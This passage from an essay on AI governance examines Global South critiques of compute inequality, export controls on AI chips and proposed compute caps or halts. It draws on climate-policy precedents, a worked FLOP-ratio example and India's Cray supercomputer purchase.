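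Png also objects to patents, because high licensing fees can stop poorer countries from adapting a technology to local conditions. This is the closest she comes to a complaint about chip controls, since a patent holder can lawfully refuse to share. Unlike a patent holder, though, a government that denies an export licence on security grounds usually won't change its decision for money.

By 2026, compute had become a topic in its own right. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) has a section on the "compute and digital infrastructure divide". Its term "Global Majority" is close to "Global South" and covers countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have suffered economic marginalisation and whose people have been treated as racial minorities. Okolo and Raji write that a leading model costs millions of dollars to train and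 may cost a billion by 2027, more than most research institutions anywhere can afford. The US has almost half of the world's data centres. Okolo and Raji call the resulting dependence on foreign systems a contemporary form of technological colonialism.

Okolo and Raji describe countries that lack compute because it is expensive and because they don't have the infrastructure to support it, not because anyone refuses to sell it to them. By their figures, only 37% of Africans use the internet. The rest would need cables and electricity before chips.

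Critics can move from saying that poorer countries lack compute to saying that rich countries withhold it by arguing that rich countries owe poorer ones help. Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024), in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, base such a duty on the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty of 1966. They argue that states owe each other cooperation in closing the AI divide, not charity, and they include "phased compute access" among the means. A state with a duty to help others obtain compute would presumably also have a duty not to block them. However, it is debatable what a general duty to cooperate requires for chips, and the US, which writes the most important chip controls, has signed the Covenant but never ratified it.

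### Effoduh and Mudeyi on rule-takers

Effoduh and Mudeyi (2025), in *TWAILing AI Governance*, put more weight on who writes the rules. They belong to Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL), a school of legal scholars who argue that international law appears neutral but sustains the hierarchy between rich and poor countries.

Effoduh and Mudeyi's main legal example is the bilateral investment treaty, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors. If an African government passes a data protection law that reduces a foreign company's profits, such a treaty may restrict what the government can do. Data therefore keeps leaving the country, and the government has limited power to stop it. They apply this argument to Free Basics, a Facebook programme that offered Africans free internet access and that they describe as a data-harvesting operation. The legal mechanism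 is plausible, but they do not give a case in which a company used an investment treaty to defeat a data law.

They approve of states that resist, such as Nigeria, which requires companies to store certain data inside the country. This makes their argument awkward to use against chip controls. Nigeria restricts where its data may go because the data is valuable, and the US restricts chip exports for a partly similar reason. If states have a right to control their own resources, the US can claim that right too.

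A TWAIL scholar could answer that identical rules have different effects when the parties are unequal. Nigeria's rule limits what rich foreigners can take from a poor country, while an American rule could limit what a poor country can build. This answer seems reasonable when the buyer is poor, but it is weaker when the buyer is China. Effoduh and Mudeyi do not make this argument. They do not discuss export controls, and neither do Png or Okolo and Raji.

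Effoduh and Mudeyi complain that the OECD's AI principles and the EU's AI Act reflect the priorities of rich countries and a few large powers. African governments have to adapt to both, much as colonies had to live under European legal codes. Effoduh and Mudeyi want a UN treaty on AI that redistributes authority and gives the Global South equitable representation in standard-setting bodies.

The exclusion is less complete than they suggest. Okolo and Raji note that Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico belong to the OECD, and that Brazil, Egypt and several other non-members follow its AI principles. Five Latin American countries helped draft the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international agreement on the subject. But no African country did, and no Global Majority country had signed the convention by July 2025. Okolo and Raji argue that these countries should help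 originate agreements, not just be invited to sign finished ones. A cap or halt that Washington and Beijing negotiated alone and then opened for signature would not meet this standard, even if its terms were fair.

Png doubts that participation is enough even when it comes early. She describes a "paradox of participation", in which institutions include Southern representatives while the harms continue and the same people control the money and the agenda. She wants Southern governments to work through their own coalitions, such as the Non-Aligned Movement and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. By her count, such coalitions represent two-thirds of the UN's membership.

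The table sets out which complaints each author makes. A dash means that the complaint plays little part in the account.

| Author | Extraction | Imposition | Exclusion | Lack of voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couldry and Mejias | Data about people's lives | – | – | – |
| Kwet | Data, rent, cheap labour | Foreign software in schools | Rich countries keep technology to themselves | – |
| Birhane | Data and profits | Systems that fit African needs badly | – | Companies decide what counts as knowledge |
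| Mohamed and colleagues | Cheap data-labelling work | Unsafe tests and discriminatory systems | – | Ethics guidelines mostly from rich countries |
| Png | Data, labour, minerals | Unsafe tests and badly fitting systems | Missing infrastructure, patents | Participation without power |
| Effoduh and Mudeyi | Data, labour, minerals | Foreign rules and biased systems | Scarce computing power, in passing | Southern states take rules that others make |
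| Okolo and Raji | – | Foreign models as the default, EU-style regulation | Cost of training, few data centres, poor connectivity | Agreements that others draft |

The later work pays more attention to exclusion, but this is a change of emphasis, since Kwet had already complained about it. The change has affected the diagnosis more than the remedies. Okolo and Raji document the compute divide, but their recommendations are mostly about policy training, regional hubs, funding and seats on standards bodies, and none is specifically about obtaining chips.

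### What civil-society coalitions ask for

In July 2026, two coalitions of Southern civil-society groups made all four complaints in a joint statement addressed to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies and civil society in Geneva. The coalitions were the Global Digital Justice Forum, which has 45 member organisations, and the Global South Alliance, which has 26, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). CIPESA, a digital-policy group for eastern and southern Africa, published the full text as *Joint Statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026).

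The coalitions charge that AI innovation has "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development". They write that a handful of US and Chinese corporations control more than 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, while Southern communities supply badly paid labour, minerals, land, energy and water. American companies own far more compute than Chinese ones, which the combined figure obscures. The market for finished systems was similarly lopsided. Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, cites an analysis by the think-tank RAND in which American language models received about 93% of visits worldwide in August 2025, and Chinese ones about 6%.

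To counter extraction, the coalitions want developers to follow the precautionary principle, which roughly means holding back when an activity might cause serious harm, even without proof that it will. They also want a binding UN treaty that would make corporations accountable for abuses in their supply chains.

To counter exclusion, the coalitions propose a public "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory that European states run jointly near Geneva. A central hub would coordinate a network of research centres and give researchers from developing countries access to compute. They also want international commitments to pay for locally led AI infrastructure in the South, under the climate-law principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. The Global South Alliance's *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) also include financing, capacity-building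 and stronger accountability for technology companies.

The joint statement does not address compute caps, export controls or a halt to AI development. The omission of export controls is a little surprising, because the coalitions name dominance in chip manufacturing as one source of corporate power. They complain about the companies that own the hardware but do not mention the governments that restrict its sale, perhaps because those restrictions have mainly hurt China, whose companies the coalitions also criticise.

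### What Southern governments ask for

Governments in the South have been more direct about hardware. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a bloc that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on the governance of non-military AI. They declared that every country has a right to benefit from, develop and use AI. They also called for cooperation that eases access to AI technology and "critical components", which presumably include chips, and avoids barriers to AI supply chains.

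A government opposing American chip controls could quote these passages, although the leaders named no country or rule. But China, the main target of those controls, is also a member of the bloc, and it would gain from freer trade in chips even if Ethiopia, another member, still could not afford any. The passages may therefore reflect China's interests as much as those of poorer countries.

The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 has wider support but weaker terms. The official text from the AI Impact Summit (2026), which India hosted, lists 90 countries, the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund as endorsers. They recognised the importance of affordable access to "AI resources" and took note of a voluntary, non-binding charter on spreading them. The text does not use the word "compute", though "AI resources" presumably include it. The US and China both endorsed the declaration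 while the US was still restricting sales of its best chips to China, so it seems unlikely that either government read it as a promise to sell. Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public.

In September 2026, BRICS leaders adopted a separate declaration, also in New Delhi, recognising that AI presents "immense opportunities" for growth and development (Zhang, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, 2026). The following month, parliamentarians from the bloc backed equitable access to AI for the Global South (IANS, *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI*, 2026).

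Governments have also asked for a say in AI governance. SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025) reports that the bloc's foreign ministers wanted it to be under the UN, with meaningful participation by developing countries. BRICS leaders had already warned in their July statement that technical standards could keep smaller companies and developing economies out of the market. A poor country might then have the chips and still be unable to sell what it built with them.

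Some leaders still talk mainly about data. In a UN speech in September 2026, the prime minister of the Bahamas used the phrase "colonisation by data", which on its face is a complaint about extraction.

Not all of these demands are for help from the North. Okolo and Raji report that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed an Africa Declaration on AI in April 2025, along with a proposed $60 billion fund to support young companies and build infrastructure. If African governments raise the money, they will want to spend much of it on foreign chips, and export controls could then harm them.

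### Moratoriums, red lines and AGI

The coalitions' joint statement, the February 2026 summit declaration and the 2025 BRICS leaders' statement do not mention a halt to the development of more capable AI.

The coalitions do want every country to suspend the sale and use of the kinds of AI they consider most dangerous to human rights, such as spyware, autonomous weapons, social scoring and systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Such a moratorium would restrict systems according to what they do, whereas a compute cap limits how many operations a developer can use to train them. Police can recognise faces with a model far too small to be affected by a cap on frontier training, and a company could train the largest model yet without building anything on the coalitions' list.

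The Global South Alliance has also asked for "red lines" on both developing and deploying AI, according to Derechos Digitales' *Global South Alliance written submission to the UN Global Dialogue* (2026). CADE's *Global South Alliance calls for rights-based and inclusive UN AI governance process* says these red lines would identify applications incompatible with human rights, democracy and societal well-being. So although a red line on development could in principle cover superintelligence, the Alliance seems to have particular uses in mind rather than a level of capability.

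BRICS leaders did address capability, calling for a "prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. They warned that AGI controlled by a few actors could worsen inequality and create new forms of technological dependence. However, they wanted research to continue ethically so that it could speed up growth in developing countries.

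The danger they describe is concentration, which governments could reduce either by spreading AGI widely or by preventing anyone from building it. The leaders clearly prefer to spread it. This makes sense if AGI is a valuable tool that people can control. But if its builders might lose control of it, spreading it to more countries would not remove that danger and could add to it.

Cyril Ramaphosa, South Africa's president, has gone further towards accepting limits. At the BRICS summit in September 2026, he proposed an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI, according to Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026). He also wanted mandatory reporting of serious incidents, safeguards that tighten as capability increases, and investment in "sovereign AI capacity" for developing countries. He did not propose a halt in the remarks Xinhua quotes,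 but such safeguards could eventually include one. His proposal shows that a Southern government can ask for limits and compute at the same time.

The general silence does not imply opposition. Png includes runaway AI among the concerns of the Northern debate and writes that the Southern debate "expands" those concerns. She objects that the Northern list is too short, not that anything on it is unimportant. But she does not argue for a halt in her paper either.

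### Less imported AI, more compute

The coalitions object to what AI companies take from the South and to some of the systems they sell there, but they also ask for the means to build more AI. Okolo and Raji report that the African Union's 2024 AI strategy includes both concerns, listing the threat data centres pose to water supplies as an environmental risk and the gap in access to AI as a structural one. Filling that gap with local data centres could make the water problem worse. The coalitions want new infrastructure to be "regenerative", but they do not explain how a data centre could be.

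Both demands can be read as demands for control, and that is the best reply to a sceptic who concludes that these critics accept the AI industry and only want a larger share of it. A country can object to relying on imported cars and also to being unable to buy machine tools, because it wants to decide for itself what to make. With its own compute, a health ministry could train a diagnostic system on local patients and turn down a foreign one that fits them badly.

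Okolo and Raji strengthen this reply by describing how exclusion leads to imposition. On their account, rich companies build the leading models on data that under-represents most of the world, and those models become the standard. Other countries have to use them, even when they fit local needs badly, because nobody nearby can afford to build an alternative.

But buying compute does not guarantee control over it. If a foreign company owns the data centre, the host country may only become more dependent, which was Kwet's point about infrastructure as debt. Even a state that owns its chips will need the supplier again when they wear out. The coalitions recognise part of this problem. They note that open-source models often depend on proprietary infrastructure, and they propose public compute as the answer. Researchers in Nairobi would then depend on whoever ran the central hub, so they would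 need a say in how it allocated computing time.

It also matters who in the country gains control. Png warns that governments and citizens often want different things. When Kenya introduced its national identity system, the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission took the government to court over privacy and discrimination. More compute would have given the Kenyan state more control without giving the Nubian minority any. Png also notes that Indigenous peoples claim rights over their own data, sometimes against the state they live in. "Sovereign AI capacity" could therefore help a government impose the kind of system that civil-society groups want to ban.

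If these critics want control, a limit on compute is not necessarily harmful. States regularly give up some freedom of action in treaties in exchange for similar promises from others. A government that helped to write a cap and could check that the US and China were obeying it might have more influence over AI than it has now. A buyer subject to another country's export control gets no promise in return and has no vote on the rule.

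## The argument that limits freeze existing advantages

A government that helps to write a compute cap gains a say over AI, but it may also be agreeing to stay behind. According to the freeze argument, limits on further AI development preserve the lead of those already ahead. The argument has five premises:

1. A few countries and companies hold most of the world's advanced AI capability.
2. A limit stops others from acquiring more, but leaves existing models, chips and skills where they are.
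3. The limit therefore preserves the gap.
4. The gap is unjust, and partly an inheritance from colonial rule.
5. The people whom the limit holds back did not consent to it.

The argument's conclusion is that the limit wrongs the countries that are behind. This version is a reconstruction, and the parts of it already in print are mostly objections to export controls. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs declares in its Global AI Governance Initiative that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and it opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct others. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that closer partnerships could help prevent "historical injustice in AI" (Ng and Chan 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*). China is an awkward advocate for the argument, because a worldwide freeze would leave it far ahead of the countries it claims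 to speak for.

### Unequal capability, and what a limit leaves in place

Hardware is unequally distributed, but AI capability may be less so. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that each further increase in compute improves a model by less, so even a company that scales up exponentially faster than its rivals will end up with little advantage, and "meek" models with small compute budgets will approach the best. If they are right, the inequality in capability will mostly disappear without intervention.

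Their result applies to models that learn to predict text from a fixed distribution of data, and it may not carry over to other kinds of training. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, expect leaders to stay ahead. As training gets cheaper, more developers can afford to reproduce an existing capability, but the leaders can use the same savings to build something better. Followers catch up only where performance has a ceiling, as with programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Where AI systems compete directly, as in financial trading, even a small lead can bring large rewards.

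If a country would catch up without limits, that would also strengthen the critic's argument in one respect, because the country has more to lose from a rule that stops it.

Limits don't have to involve *grandfathering*, which means letting existing holders keep what a new rule forbids others to acquire. The second premise assumes that they do. A treaty could require companies to withdraw models above the cap. It could also put existing chips under international supervision, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes for some chips. Supporters of compute governance don't have to defend the present distribution of compute either. Sastry and colleagues themselves write that narrowing the compute gap may become important.

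But some advantages are hard to take away. An inspector can count chips, but would struggle to show that a company had deleted every copy of a model, and engineers who have managed a huge training run will remember how. The leaders will also have the most influence over the terms, and they may not sign a deal that ends their lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a verified pause between the US and China from 2035 to 2040. In the model, both countries gain from lower risk and lower development costs while keeping their shares of strategic control. This is probably good news for anyone who wants the two to agree, but it is close to what a critic in a country outside the deal would predict. Compute also keeps growing during the modelled pause, so a leader could come out of it with more hardware than it had at the start.

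### Does a limit preserve the gap? A worked example

Suppose the largest training run in a hypothetical leading country uses 10^26 FLOP and grows fivefold a year, while a follower's uses 10^23 and grows threefold. The leader starts 1,000 times ahead. After three years without a limit, its largest run has grown 125-fold and the follower's 27-fold, so the leader is about 4,600 times ahead.

The table compares this with five possible rules, counting the largest training run behind any model that each side may still use.

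| Rule | Leader after three years (FLOP) | Follower after three years (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.25 × 10^28 | 2.7 × 10^24 | about 4,600 |
| All new training stops at once; old models stay in use | 10^26 | 10^23 | 1,000 |
| No new run above 10^26; old models stay in use | 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^24 | about 37 |
| No new run above 10^24; old models stay in use | 10^26 | 10^24 | 100 |
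| No new run above 10^24; older models above the cap are withdrawn | 10^24 | 10^24 | 1 |
| Only the follower is held at its present level | 1.25 × 10^28 | 10^23 | 125,000 |

A complete stop preserves the gap, as the third premise predicts. But if the gap was widening, the follower ends up relatively better off than it would have been with no limit. Whether a freeze hurts a follower's relative position depends on how fast it would otherwise have grown. If the follower's runs had grown tenfold a year, three years without a limit would have cut the ratio from 1,000 to 125, and a freeze would have prevented that gain. Most poor countries do not seem to be in that position. Africa's data-centre capacity will grow more slowly than the world's up to 2030, according to a forecast reported by TechAfrica News.

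A critic can reply that growth rates change. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders*, an essay on American control of AI infrastructure, says that the US was losing its semiconductor industry to Japan in the 1980s and that trade restrictions failed to prevent the loss. Few people would have predicted this from the growth rates of 1960. A country that now has no prospect of catching up might still do so unexpectedly, and a permanent legal limit could remove that chance.

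If old models can stay in use, a low cap eventually leaves the follower further behind than a high one. A cap of 10^26 binds only the leader at first, and the follower would catch up in a little over six years. A cap of 10^24 is stricter, and perhaps safer, but the follower reaches it after about two years and then stays 100 times behind the leader's old model. Withdrawing the old models removes this problem.

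A limit that holds back only the follower leaves it far worse off than no limit would. Export controls work roughly this way, though they rarely stop a buyer completely, and a halt could too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on how governments might stop dangerous AI development, considers whether it might be more politically viable for the US to make other countries halt first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the reverse in a scenario where China threatens war over an American AI breakthrough and the two governments sign a deal under which inspectors mostly monitor the US. If a deal like that held the leader at 10^26 and left the follower free, the ratio would fall to about 37, as it does under the high cap.

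Whether a limit freezes an existing advantage depends on whom it binds and what it grandfathers. The charge is false for some rules in the table and understates the effect of the last one.

### What the ratio leaves out

A count of FLOP does not show how good a model is, because better algorithms get more out of the same computation. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute needed to classify images at a fixed accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If training in the example improved at that rate, a run in year three would be worth sixteen times as much as an equal run today. The leader's grandfathered model would gain nothing from this, because the leader trained it with the old methods. Under the cap of 10^24, its effective advantage would therefore fall from 100 to about six after three years, and disappear after about five. (A regulator who thought the old model dangerous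 would have to keep lowering the cap.)

It is debatable whether algorithms would improve that fast under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that past gains depended heavily on scale. Frontier developers gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while developers of small models gained far less, so a limit on compute might slow progress substantially. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests instead that researchers developed methods suited to large runs because compute was growing. Under a lasting constraint, they might look for methods suited to small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) calculates what fraction of a catalogue of past innovations developers could still have made under various caps, and concludes that caps alone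 are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If that is right, grandfathered models would lose their advantage fairly quickly, and the freeze argument would be weaker against a cap than the raw ratio suggests.

The ratio also leaves out other people's models. A country whose own largest run used 10^23 FLOP can download a much better model if a foreign developer publishes one. Ng and Chan report that Chinese open models appeal to users across the developing world, often because they cost less than American ones. A cap or halt would stop the supply of better models to these users, a loss the ratio doesn't measure. But most leading American models are available only over the internet from the companies that own them, and The Cairo Review points out that a company or its government can cut off that access at any time.

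Developers also need chips to run their models, so even when training runs are equal in size, a leader with a thousand times as many chips can run many more copies and serve many more customers. Skills matter too. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, argues in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026) that access to AI without the capability to use it does not amount to inclusion.

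Most importantly, a ratio does not measure how well off anyone is. A country 4,600 times behind the leader might still have cheap diagnoses and good translation that it would never have had under a cap, or frontier systems might do it serious harm. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues expect the effects of highly capable AI to fall disproportionately on Southern countries with long-standing vulnerabilities, such as weak state institutions, recurring armed conflict, or economies that depend on labour-intensive exports. A government that believed this could reasonably prefer to stay 1,000 times behind a leader that had stopped advancing.

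### Injustice and consent

The fourth premise is that the gap is unjust and partly colonial. The colonial claim has some exceptions. In the 2023 census of cloud regions, South Korea, Singapore and India, all former colonies, were among the countries with the best chips for rent. Spain and Belgium, both former imperial powers, had no AI chips for rent.

These exceptions show that colonial history does not settle a country's position. They do not show that it has no effect, since it helps to explain which countries had the capital, universities and electricity to start an AI industry early. In any case, a gap can be unjust whatever its origin. *Silicon Borders* takes three arguments for this from political philosophy and applies them to US restrictions on chips, models and cloud access:

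- Aaron James's work supports a *level playing field* argument. Trade is a cooperative practice and should offer fair gains to everyone who takes part. James's own example is strict intellectual property rules, which may be fair between rich countries but unfair to poor ones that lose the chance to gain. Chip restrictions could tilt the field in the same way.
- Laura Valentini's work supports an argument from *coercion*. Those who restrict other people's freedom owe them a justification that respects them as equals, and a country that controls the supply of AI restricts everyone who depends on it.
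- Charles Beitz's work supports an argument from *interdependence*. Where economies depend on each other, countries should share essential resources fairly. AI infrastructure is man-made, but it increasingly plays a role like that of energy or water.

Defenders of the restrictions usually reply that adversaries could use advanced AI for weapons or cyberattacks, and that a lead of a few years may give the US time to develop the technology safely. The Cairo Review essay answers that justice may impose strict requirements that a government can't simply weigh against its other interests. It also doubts that the restrictions work, since they encourage China to develop its own chips, and warns that governments could abuse the powers involved. It asks for controls limited to truly strategic technology, rather than unrestricted access.

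All three arguments are about restrictions that one country imposes on others, so they are somewhat weaker against a cap that binds everyone. The coercion argument is the weakest of the three in that case, at least if the affected states have agreed to the cap. The argument about fair gains is stronger, because a rule that is the same for everyone can still leave latecomers with little to gain.

Consent matters here because a treaty binds only the states that join it, so a defender of a halt can say that every country it binds has consented. Export controls also affect countries that never agreed to them. *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026), from the Indian think-tank Takshashila Institution, argues that countries like India are affected by American chip policy but have no say in it, even though India's chip designers are part of the supply chain. The Institution does not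 want China to dominate AI either, but it objects to access to chips depending on the mood of the US administration.

Countries can also consent to a treaty under pressure. If only members may operate advanced chips, a country that refuses to join loses the use of them. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission to the UN, says that powerful countries have already "arm-twisted" developing ones into digital trade deals that don't suit them. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) supports international rules to prevent an AI catastrophe, but warns that Southern countries will be deeply suspicious of the rules and give them little support if they have to fight for a voice in them. Nobody asked these countries to consent to the race for more capable AI either, so if a lack of consent is an objection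 to limits, it is also an objection to the race.

### Agarwal and Narain on "environmental colonialism"

Critics of climate policy had already made a very similar argument. In 1990 the World Resources Institute (WRI), a research group in Washington, published estimates of how much each country contributed to global warming, and India came fifth. In *Global Warming in an Unequal World*, Agarwal and Narain (1991) of the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian pressure group, described the idea that India and China should share the blame as an example of "environmental colonialism".

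They mostly used WRI's own emissions data but disputed how it had divided up the earth's capacity to absorb the gases. By WRI's figures, the world emitted 31,100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and oceans and vegetation absorbed 17,500 million. The other 13,600 million accumulated in the atmosphere. WRI divided that remainder among countries in proportion to their total emissions. This gave the biggest polluter the most credit for absorption, even though crediting every country with the same percentage sounds neutral. The US got credit for 2,519 million tonnes and India for 604 million. India had 3.4 times as many people, so the American credit per person was about fourteen times as large.

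In later terms, WRI's method grandfathered emissions, because what a country already used determined what it was entitled to. Agarwal and Narain gave every person an equal share instead:

1. They divided the natural absorption among countries by population, which gave each country its permissible emissions.
2. They compared these with its actual emissions.
3. They assigned the unused shares of low emitters to the high emitters, as if the low emitters had sold them.
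4. They counted only what was left over as a country's contribution to warming.

India's contribution fell from 230 million tonnes of carbon equivalent to 0.7 million, and China's from 380 million to 35 million, while the US's rose from 1,000 million to 1,532 million. The industrialised countries' share rose from 53% to 67%, or to about 79% with a more typical figure for Brazilian deforestation.

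Agarwal and Narain also made almost the same argument about energy use. Western governments were then talking, at most, about stabilising or slightly reducing theirs. Agarwal and Narain wrote that stabilising it would maintain the inequality between rich and poor countries. Would developing countries be allowed to reach Western levels, they asked, "or is our quota of the global atmosphere finished?" They distinguished the "survival emissions" of a subsistence farmer's rice field from the "luxury emissions" of a large car, and complained that Western negotiators treated a Chinese family's hope of owning a refrigerator as a threat to the planet.

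They accepted limits but objected to how the shares were divided. They proposed tradeable quotas in proportion to population, under which India would have received $8.3 billion a year for its unused share. The US would have paid $6.3 billion for other countries' quotas and another $38.3 billion in fines to a climate fund.

The paper was controversial. In a debate excerpted in Down To Earth's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*, the Chinese geographer Zhao Songqiao replied under the heading "Environmental colonialism: Term too strong", even though China would have received more from the quota scheme than any other country. Another reply, in India Environment Portal's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*, argued that Southern scientists could not participate effectively without the data and methods that Northern scientists had. Compute limits raise the same difficulty, since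 a few American and Chinese companies hold most of what a government would need to know about frontier training.

### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Under the principle of *common but differentiated responsibilities*, all states share a duty, but those that caused more of a problem and can do more about it owe more. The 1992 UN climate convention includes this principle. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) cites the Kyoto Protocol as a major example, in which every state is accountable for addressing climate change but the rules allow for differences in development.

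Southern governments fought to keep the principle. Abungu, Malonza and Adan describe how India pressed for it at the Paris climate conference in 2015, arguing that poor countries needed room to grow within the remaining carbon budget. In the final agreement, developed countries "should" take the lead with absolute, economy-wide emissions cuts, while the text only encourages developing countries to move towards such targets. India was already the world's third-largest emitter, so the principle can also protect a large power, and China could use it similarly over AI limits.

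The civil-society coalitions that apply the principle to AI mainly use it to ask for money. In its submission, the Global Digital Justice Forum calls the principle a "ground norm" for international AI governance, citing the lasting effects of extraction in the digital economy, which fall mostly on the South. The Forum does not apply the principle to a compute cap.

An agreement to limit AI could place more of the burden on the leaders. They would stop first, accept the lowest caps relative to what they could build, and pay for inspections. They could also compensate followers. For example, if an agreement bound mainly the US, China might receive the previous generation of AI models or direct economic benefits from American growth. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits gases that destroy the ozone layer, is a precedent. It gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply and later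 a fund to help them.

Such differences can affect the pace and the cost, but probably not the cap itself. If a system trained above some level would endanger everyone, it would do so wherever it was developed. A poor country could be given more time and help to reach the cap, but supporters of the cap could not let it go higher.

### Chang on kicking away the ladder

The economist Ha-Joon Chang gave another version of the argument in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002). Britain and the US protected their young industries with tariffs and subsidies while they were catching up. Once ahead, they pressed poorer countries to give up those policies and adopt free trade. Chang took his title from the nineteenth-century German economist Friedrich List, who accused Britain of climbing to the top and then kicking the ladder away.

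Applied to compute, Chang's argument would be that American companies got ahead by training ever larger models with few restrictions, and that a cap would now forbid others to do the same. This is again a reconstruction, since Chang did not write about compute. It adds to the carbon argument because Chang's complaint is about the means of catching up, not the size of anyone's share. A country might have plenty of chips per person and still be unable to catch up if the rules forbade the method the leaders used.

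The rich countries Chang describes no longer needed tariffs when they told others to abandon them, but frontier AI developers still rely on larger training runs. A cap that binds these developers therefore limits their own progress too. The comparison fits much better when the leader exempts itself or has found a way to keep improving without larger runs.

Poorer countries have sometimes succeeded in loosening international rules. Chang counts strict patent rules among the things that hold these countries back, and Abungu and colleagues describe how those rules changed. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property required members to protect patents, including those on medicines, for at least twenty years. During the AIDS crisis, South Africa and other developing countries argued that public health mattered more. In 2001 the members confirmed that governments could license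 local firms to make patented drugs without the owner's consent, and in 2003 they let countries without drug factories import the copies. A compute treaty could include similar exceptions for health or agriculture, though most work in those fields needs far less compute than any proposed cap would allow.

### Carbon budgets and compute caps

The climate comparison is useful but fails in several places. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so the harm depends on the total, which governments can divide into shares and trade. Supporters of a cap on single training runs worry instead about the most capable system that anyone builds. A thousand small runs are less dangerous than one run a thousand times larger, and dividing a forbidden run into equal shares would benefit nobody.

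Equal shares make more sense for a cap on how many chips each country may hold. Based on Guy Zibi's estimate of Africa's compute, they would entitle the continent to about a hundred times what it has now. But if countries could sell their shares, as Agarwal and Narain proposed for carbon, the chips might well stay in the US while the money went to Africa. This would be fairer in one way than the present arrangement, but it wouldn't help a government that wanted its own AI industry.

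Carbon dioxide emitted a century ago is still in the atmosphere, so a rich country's past emissions reduce what a poor one can safely emit. A past training run doesn't use up a shared budget in this way, and it may even help latecomers if the developer publishes the model or the methods. The case that leading AI countries owe a historical debt therefore has to rest on something else, such as the data and labour that went into the models.

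Relative position probably matters more for AI than for carbon emissions, because a large lead in AI might give a country power over its neighbours, while high emissions don't. A country that is behind may therefore have reason to fear a limit that freezes the gap, even if the limit doesn't make it poorer.

Agarwal and Narain's paper also contains a less famous proposal that fits a halt better than their carbon quotas do. CFCs, the gases then used in refrigerators, have no natural sink, so there was no safe amount to divide. Agarwal and Narain therefore gave no country a share, and proposed a ban on producing chemicals that the atmosphere cannot cleanse. Critics of a compute cap can reasonably demand equal shares if compute is like carbon dioxide, with some safe total. If superintelligence is like CFCs, the equal share is zero, and the countries leading in AI have the most to give up.

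## Export controls on AI chips as a test of the charge

No compute cap or halt treaty is in force, so export controls are the only kind of limit critics can judge by its results. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it restricted sales of fast computers long before that.

### India and the Cray supercomputer

In the mid-1980s India tried to buy an American supercomputer for weather forecasting. According to the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987), a minister told India's upper house in November 1987 that the US had agreed to release one Cray model, the XMP-14, but not the more powerful XMP-24. He said the smaller machine met India's needs. In the usual, simpler version of the story, the US refused and India built its own. That version appears in C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India*, a set of slides from the state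 research centre that built the Indian machine.

NCMRWF, the Indian weather centre that received the Cray XMP-14, dates its inauguration to March 1989. The US sold the computer under strict conditions and kept it under direct American security until 1994, according to India Environment Portal's *Fray over Cray*. According to a recollection in Geospatial World, India's space agency needed 12 to 18 hours to process a single airborne radar scene on its own computer, but could not realistically use the Cray because a US-appointed gatekeeper watched who came in and what they were processing.

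India founded C-DAC in 1988 to build a machine that could perform more than a billion operations a second. The centre delivered the PARAM 8000 in July 1991, after 300 person-years of work, and later sold 30 PARAM machines, four of them abroad. The machines were harder to use than a Cray because buyers had to adapt their own programs. In Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray*, a former C-DAC engineer who had moved to Cray's owner likened the PARAM to a prototype and the Cray to a product. In reply, Vijay Bhatkar, who had led the PARAM project, criticised Indian buyers rather than the American licensing system, saying it was a "colonial, slavish" mentality to think anything Western was better.

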